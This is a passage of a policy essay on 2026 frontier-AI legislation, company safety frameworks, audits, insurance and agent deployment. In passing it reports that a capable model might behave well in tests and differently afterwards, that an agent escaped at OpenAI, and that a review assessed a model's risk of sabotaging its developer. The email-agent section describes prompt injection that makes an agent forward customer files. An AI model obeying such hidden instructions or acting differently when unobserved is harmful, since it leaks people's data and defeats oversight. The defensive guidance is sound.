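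MONITOR would license models, which would put the burden of proof on the companies that know most about them. A regulator wouldn't have to discover a danger before acting, because a model would stay off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe enough. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. Licensing could also help developers, since a published standard and a right of appeal are better than a letter giving them 90 minutes to comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models.

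The argument for SAFE is that government evaluators could see what happens inside a company. An evaluator at OpenAI might have understood the warning signs that its leaders missed, and would have had less reason than they did to keep the tests running. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Sara Jacobs promises a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise".

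Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Licensing advanced models is useful only if testers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A model much more capable than its testers may behave well in a test and differently afterwards, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. On this view, regulators should not approve such a model until there is a reliable way to check it.

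That argument is hard to dismiss, but it better supports a ban that ends when reliable checks exist than a permanent one. A ban also needs a definition of superintelligence that developers can apply during training. An American ban would need similar limits abroad to prevent the danger rather than move it, so that part of the China argument still holds. SAFE's power over the pace of development may be more practical, because a regulator could tighten or loosen the limits as evidence arrived.

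### Expertise, capture and delay

All of these bills depend on the few people who understand frontier models. The June draft would have given the Commerce Department's testing center $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. At $400,000 a person including overheads, that would pay for 250 people, about seven times as many as the European Union's evaluation unit had in August. Funding therefore need not be an obstacle, although federal pay scales might be. The July bill is weaker on this point, which is the main complaint of *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Private verifiers can pay market salaries, but the government still needs people who can judge whether those verifiers are competent.

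Capture is a more serious problem for the private verifiers. Perhaps half a dozen developers would meet FRONTIER's test for "very large", so each verifier would depend on a handful of customers who could choose another verifier. Credit rating agencies had the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. FRONTIER would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on it every year. A verifier could also lose its license if a model it had passed proved unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored it. That is a good incentive, but catastrophes are rare, and a lenient verifier might do well for years before one exposed it. Congress could reduce the problem by having the regulator assign verifiers and collect their fees.

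Government evaluators who work inside a company for years may start to see problems as its managers do, or hope for a job there. For this reason, the American nuclear regulator moves the inspectors it stations at power plants after a few years. A president could also misuse SAFE. It would let the administration that fought Anthropic in court and shut down its models limit how fast the company develops new ones. FRONTIER's hearings and time limits would be worth adding to SAFE.

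Critics of licensing worry that it would delay useful models. If a model stays at the frontier for six months, a 30-day review takes a sixth of that time from its users. This delay matters for a model that helps doctors or finds security flaws. The regulator could reduce the harm by letting approved hospitals and security teams use the model during the review, much as the June order does for its trusted partners. A review with a fixed cost would also burden a small developer more than Google, relative to its size, but most small developers would be exempt if the license applied only to frontier models.

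Requiring a license only at release creates another problem, because a developer could use its model internally during the review. The developer would then benefit from dangerous capabilities that the review kept from the public, and might be in no hurry to finish it. Testing before internal use, as in SAFE, avoids this.

SAFE's greatest weakness is the 18-month delay before most of its duties begin. If Trump signed the bill on July 1, 2027, they would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. Hashim and colleagues call this "a very, very long wait". METR found that the length of task that models can complete doubles about every seven months. At that pace, it would grow about sixfold during the delay.

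Delaying some duties makes sense because the regulator would have to hire evaluators and write standards. The European Union had to postpone its rules on high-risk AI partly because the standards were late. But the largest developers already publish safety frameworks under California law, so they could report incidents and protect their model weights within weeks. Congress could start those duties at once, require tests after six months and leave only the detailed standards for later. The emergency orders help in the meantime, but the secretary would rely on whatever the companies chose to disclose.

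### Why Congress had passed nothing by December

In mid-September, two weeks before he signed the accord, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), which reported both remarks, found that neither party had united behind a plan. A Republican who backed a strict bill would have had to oppose Trump weeks before an election, and Trump could still have vetoed the bill.

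Democrats wanted stronger regulation but disagreed about whether to accept preemption of state laws in return. Trahan accepted preemption in the summer, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Cantwell was not part of the talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. A bill with the preemption that industry wanted therefore risked losing Democratic support, and some conservatives, such as Roy, also disliked preemption.

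The bills also went through rival committees, because they gave the work to different departments. FRONTIER assigned it to Commerce. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal assigned it to the Energy Department, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers who skipped the department's tests would face a deployment ban and fines of at least $1 million a day. A third bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Each bill would give power to a different committee, whose members have little reason to support a rival's version. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the House sent that bill to two committees. In the Senate, Cruz canceled a session to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to work on child safety.

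The effect of lobbying is harder to judge, but it probably did more to divide support among several bills than to kill any one of them. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million and supports light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Safety groups also lobbied, and their campaign against preemption seems to have worked. Schiff said in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", though they did not all want the same regulation.

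By September, Congress also had too little time. John Barrasso, the Republicans' second-ranking senator, did not expect a vote on any AI bill in the weeks before the midterm elections. Senator John Kennedy had a bill to make companies build their own "kill switch". He said in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections, and probably in the weeks after them. MONITOR appeared on December 3, one month before the end of the two-year Congress. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of FRONTIER and MONITOR will have to reintroduce them in January.

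### What the midterms change

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and from January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants strong federal standards and independent testing. In October she set out six principles for a law on frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). A bill that overrides state laws in exchange for light federal duties now has little chance. Committees can also demand documents, so they may get to read the testing framework that the White House has kept secret.

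Democrats still can't pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Maloy's support for SAFE therefore matters beyond one vote, because it gives other Republicans an example to follow. Leaders could also attach a short list of duties, such as incident reports and emergency orders, to the annual defense bill, which presidents rarely veto. That approach might fail, as it did when Republicans tried to pass their ban on state AI laws that way in 2025.

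## What companies can do while little is required

Until legislatures act, developers decide largely for themselves how dangerous a model must be before they hold it back, and the companies that use AI decide how much of their business to hand over to it. Both can take precautions that no law requires. Outsiders can check some of these precautions much more easily than others.

### How a safety framework leads to a decision

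A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It starts with a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for that capability. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add stronger safeguards, and senior managers then decide whether these are good enough to go ahead.

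Suppose a new model answers virology questions better than most doctoral students. That doesn't prove it would help a beginner in a laboratory, so the developer runs a trial in which some volunteers attempt practical tasks with the model and others without it. If the volunteers with the model do much better, the developer adds classifiers, which are smaller models that scan questions and answers for dangerous content, and tightens security around the model's weights. It then pays people to try to get past the classifiers, and should delay the release if they succeed easily.

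The developer sets the threshold, designs the trial and judges the result itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the level of safety.

### Anthropic's policy and the pause it dropped

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. When it announced the third version, Anthropic (2026) described the original as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would move to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic activated the third level in May 2025, mainly to guard against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It left the fourth and later levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

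*PC Gamer* quotes the policy's original wording, under which the system also ["implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models"] if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed the company's commitment to pause dangerous AI development, a change covered in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the original promise as covering both development and deployment.

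Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results had become ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the federal government had turned away from safety. Third, some of the higher safeguards, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

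The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", and a detailed risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic's defense is reasonable as far as it goes. If a cautious developer stops alone, less cautious ones may overtake it. The company also changed its policy openly, when it could have kept the pause on paper by defining the fourth level so loosely that any model would pass. But rivals were always likely to be racing when the time came to pause, so the promise was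 worth little from the start because it could not survive competition.

Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four more times by July 8, according to its policy page. The company addresses its legal duties in other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy might not violate SB 53.

### A threshold met by forecast

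On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording of the company's stock market filings changed before then. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

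A company reaches this threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

Because Anthropic met the threshold, its policy calls for it to record its critical development work, use AI to search the records for suspicious behavior by people or models, and do more demanding security and alignment work. Meeting the threshold did not commit the company to stop or slow down. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

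Letting forecasts count is a sensible answer to the evidence dilemma, since benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. But it makes the decision harder to check, because Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the same trend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed.

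### Do companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scores 16 companies on public evidence that they met the eight commitments of 2023. The 16 are the original 15 companies and Apple, which joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

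A company that scored zero on weight security may have protected its weights well and published nothing about it. But the 2023 promises were meant to earn public trust, and if a company publishes nothing, customers can't tell whether it kept its word.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, takes a broader approach in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. An independent panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. The indicators cover six areas, from present harms to whether a company has a credible plan for controlling very capable systems. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the leading scores on a scale where an A is worth 4.0: Anthropic had 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C). The panel gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek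 and Mistral.

The best grade for information sharing was a B+, but for existential safety, which covers losing control of AI, the best was a D+ and six companies failed. Companies seem more willing to describe a danger than able to show they can manage it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The exact scores deserve less weight, because a panel must decide how to combine things as different as whistleblower policies and bioweapons tests.

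METR has examined one company, Anthropic, in much greater depth. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and found the evidence generally clear. In May, METR reviewed a different report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case on the risks of automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size and framing, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

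The third case is Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". One set of figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

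"Less than two" was therefore an accurate best guess but a misleading summary. The public learned this only because an outsider could read both versions. No other developer in the index has published anything comparable, so Anthropic's flaws are more visible partly because it let someone look for them.

### What makes an outside audit credible

An auditor needs enough access to find problems that the company has missed or would prefer to hide. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on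 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times.

An auditor's independence depends mostly on money and on who can end the relationship. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models for the work, but Anthropic had invited METR and could decline to do so again. The companies that signed the White House accord must hire auditors by December 31. They could reduce this problem by agreeing to long contracts that they can't cancel over an unwelcome finding.

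The November assessment was weakest on publication. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR was at least allowed to disclose that there were redactions and describe them in general terms. A better arrangement would send the full version to a government body that could check whether the redactions were justified.

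An audit's scope matters as much as these conditions, since an audit like the one in Illinois's law checks only compliance. A company that advertises an audit should publish what it asked the auditor to check.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and boards

Reporting an incident promptly can help other developers, as Anthropic showed when it searched its own records after the Hugging Face break-in. The useful details are often embarrassing to the company reporting them. For example, another company could use the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed to review its own alerts, but it would have learned much less from a statement about only the final break-in.

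Near misses are harder to collect, because nobody outside a company notices if it doesn't report them. American aviation has had a workable system since 1976. Pilots and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. AI developers could fund a similar body without waiting for a law. It would need to be separate from any regulator that could fine them, and to publish its findings without naming sources.

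Employees are the other early source of warnings. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI later released former staff from these agreements. A developer that wants to hear about problems can protect every employee and contractor who reports them, which goes beyond what SB 53 requires. It can also state in writing that no confidentiality agreement stops anyone from contacting a regulator. Anthropic has a published policy against retaliation for reports that it has broken its scaling policy. Internal reporting works best if reports go to directors rather than to managers who have a launch date to meet.

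Those directors also need the power to act. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did so in November 2023, but he was back within five days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI has since told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its safety committee can halt a release, a commitment with more force than an internal policy. Anthropic has a trust of outsiders that helps to choose its directors, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. A board's safety powers are most believable if it has used them and the company has accepted the consequences.

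### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurers can act as private inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring boilers in Connecticut in 1866 and sent engineers to examine them, because preventing explosions saved it money. An AI insurer could charge less to a company that limits what its agents can do, keeps good logs and lets outsiders test its systems. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised, and several smaller firms now insure against mistakes by chatbots and agents.

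Many ordinary policies, by contrast, are becoming less likely to cover harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. A business may therefore learn only when it makes a claim that its usual policy doesn't cover a chatbot's mistake. Cyber policies often exclude war, and since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks. If a foreign government used a stolen AI model to attack a hospital, the insurer might refuse to pay.

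Insurers worry more about many losses at once than about any single accident. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so premiums from thousands of homes can cover the few that burn. A flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses for thousands of customers simultaneously. Insurance therefore works well for leaks, bad advice and mistaken refunds, but poorly for the catastrophes that frontier rules address. A policy's limit also caps the insurer's losses, just as a developer's assets cap what it can pay.

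### A shared limit on capability

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. They presented this as a starting point for shared safety standards. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify a number for that limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

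OpenAI's preferred metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss over a long text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the ability to predict text underlies most of what models can do. He also published the company's own scores to encourage others to do the same.

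Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, so it misses capability gained later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which weakened lawmakers' compute thresholds in the same way.

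Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but called loss "an excellent research tool" and a flawed basis for a limit. Lorica explains that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the wait to develop better training methods and then jump ahead when the limit rose.

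The measure is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, although it could still do almost everything. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones could work. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 8, and its developer then made it treat one token in a hundred as a one-in-a-billion event, its perplexity would rise from 8 to about 9.6 with little loss of useful ability.

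Larsen and colleagues would prefer developers to limit unused progress in algorithms as well, but they support the idea even without that, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. That seems right, because a flawed limit that someone outside the companies can verify would be better than none, and the companies could revise it. Without a verifier, each developer would have to trust its rivals' account of their own training data. In September, after an agent escaped, OpenAI suspended both the training and the testing of its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". A company can evidently pause without an agreement, but an agreement would reduce the competitive disadvantage.

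### Could competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. A pact between AI companies to delay better models would limit what customers can buy, and a safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition led to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument, reasoning that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

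European law has a similar rule. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI developers to hold back a dangerous technology would be different, because the carmakers held back one that protected the public. But a developer's lawyer would notice that both agreements limit technical development.

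Approval from officials gives companies little protection against antitrust suits. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved. Even if the Justice Department declined to sue over a pact that the White House supported, state attorneys general and customers could still sue, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

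Companies have several options that carry less antitrust risk. They may lobby together for a statute that would slow them all. They may ask the Justice Department how it would treat a plan before they adopt it. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand reports from developers, also gives companies an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that the government formally sponsors. And each company may independently decide to respect the same published limit, because similar conduct is not illegal without an agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea roughly as limits that developers could adopt individually. A court might still infer an agreement if rivals publicly invited one another to accept a limit and then all did so.

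No court has ruled on a safety pact between AI developers, and the risk of breaking competition law varies greatly with the pact's terms. Sharing test methods or warnings about escaped agents should carry fairly little legal risk. Agreeing not to release a product before a certain date is much riskier. Developers can reasonably ask Congress for an exemption, but competition law is a poor reason to neglect precautions that each could take alone.

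### A firm that gives an agent its email

A company that only uses AI can't change how the developer trained the model, but it decides what the model can access. The law often leaves responsibility unclear, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that it is unsettled whether developers or buyers should answer for an AI system. Customers usually complain to the company they dealt with. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

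A hypothetical firm with 300 employees sells heating equipment and holds records on 50,000 customers. It wants an AI agent to read and answer customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds.

The firm should begin by listing the systems and data the agent could reach. The list often includes things the firm didn't expect. The shared mailbox may contain passport scans and password-reset links, and the customer database may be connected to payroll. Staff may also have linked other AI tools to the same accounts without telling anyone. The firm should name an employee responsible for each system on the list.

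The next step is to limit permissions, which protects the firm even if the model misbehaves. The programmer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent that answers email has all three, so a stranger could send it a message with hidden instructions to forward customer files to another address, and the agent might follow them. In 2025 researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data, a flaw Microsoft then fixed.

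Making the agent unable to carry out such instructions helps much more than telling it to ignore them, which helps only a little. The firm can give the agent its own account instead of an employee's, let it see only the record of the customer who wrote, and allow it to reply only to the address already on that record. The software around the model should enforce these limits, so that the attack fails even if the agent is completely fooled. Putting the limits in the model's instructions is less reliable because an attacker can persuade the model to break them.

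Logs should record every message the agent read, every action it took and which version of the model was running. They should be stored on a system the agent can't edit. Someone also has to look at them, so the firm should set a few automatic alarms, such as one that goes off if the agent opens more than 100 customer records in an hour.

A person should approve any agent action the firm cannot easily undo, such as deleting a record, sending a message to many customers or paying a refund above $100. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 emails a week and 60 of them, or 3%, need approval. At three minutes each, an employee would spend three hours a week on them. If the share rose to 30%, the work would take 30 hours and the employee would probably start approving without reading. The firm should therefore keep the list of actions that need approval short and show the approver the customer's original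 message, since the agent's summary may be wrong. It can also make some actions reversible by holding outgoing email for ten minutes or keeping deleted records for a month.

The contract with the supplier determines who pays when these measures fail. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to a year's fees. If the firm pays $30,000 a year and a leak costs it $10 for each of its 50,000 customers, it would lose $500,000 and recover at most $30,000 from the supplier. A firm of this size may not be able to negotiate a higher limit, but it can compare suppliers and check whether its insurance excludes AI. It should also ask for a ban on training with its data, notice before the supplier changes the model, and prompt warning of security incidents. A firm with European customers generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator, so a supplier's promise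 to give notice within a month would be little help.

Finally, the firm needs an incident plan. It should cover who may switch the agent off at a weekend, how to cancel its passwords and access keys, whom to notify, and how staff would answer email without it. If nobody can do the job without the agent, managers will hesitate to switch it off when they should. The firm should rehearse the plan once before launch, including restoring the customer database from a backup.

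### What the NIST and ISO standards add

The main American guide is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It has four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the uses and risks), measure (test and monitor them), and manage (decide what to do about them). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes a management system for AI, and a company can pay an independent body to certify that it complies. The table relates both to the heating firm's steps.

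| Step | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Govern and map: list AI systems, their uses and the people affected | Document data, tools and other resources; assess effects on people |
| Limited permissions | Measure: evaluate security and resilience | Few details; firms usually rely on a separate security standard, ISO/IEC 27001 |
| Logging | Measure: monitor the system in use | Decide when the system must record events |
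| Human approval | Map: define how people oversee the system | Set rules for responsible use |
| Contract terms | Govern: manage risks from suppliers | Divide responsibilities among suppliers, partners and customers |
| Incident plan | Manage: respond, recover and switch the system off | Plan how to tell users about incidents |

Both documents describe a process for deciding such things as whether to limit refunds to $100 or let an agent reply only to known addresses. They leave the decisions to the firm, which can follow the process and still decide badly. An ISO certificate shows that a company manages its AI in an organized way, but not that a particular model is safe. It may also cover only one department, so a buyer should ask to see its scope.

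The standards also do little about frontier risks. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI discusses biological weapons and cyberattacks but sets no level of capability at which a developer must stop. A firm that buys access to a model can't test for these dangers anyway. Neither standard replaces the law, and following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company the presumption of compliance with the AI Act that following an official European standard would. But under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company accused of certain violations can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's supplement.

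### Does voluntary practice prepare law or postpone it?

The Texas law shows how voluntary practice can gain legal force. Safety frameworks are a stronger example, because California, New York and the EU now require large developers to have one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, before any of these rules existed, and GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the rules. Legislators could see that the idea was workable, and developers could hardly call a duty impossible when they were already carrying it out. Outside reviews may also become a legal requirement, since METR's experience with redactions shows legislators which rights an auditor needs.

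Others argue that companies make promises so that laws will seem unnecessary. When OpenAI published a set of policy ideas in April 2026, critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought some of the proposals on audits and incident reports were good, but pointed to lobbying by Leading the Future, the political fund that OpenAI's president backs. Voluntary practice can also weaken later laws, because legislators who copy what companies already do will copy the gaps as well. The main weakness of both SB 53 and the companies' frameworks is that developers set their own standards.

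The record so far supports the first view on the form of rules and the second on their timing. Companies worked out how to write a framework, run a dangerous-capability test and admit an outside evaluator, and regulators would have struggled to invent these procedures alone. But the pause commitments would have burdened companies most, and four leading developers weakened or abandoned them before any American law could make them binding. Some people inside the companies have drawn the same conclusion. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki argued in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to The Rundown AI, he wants voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.
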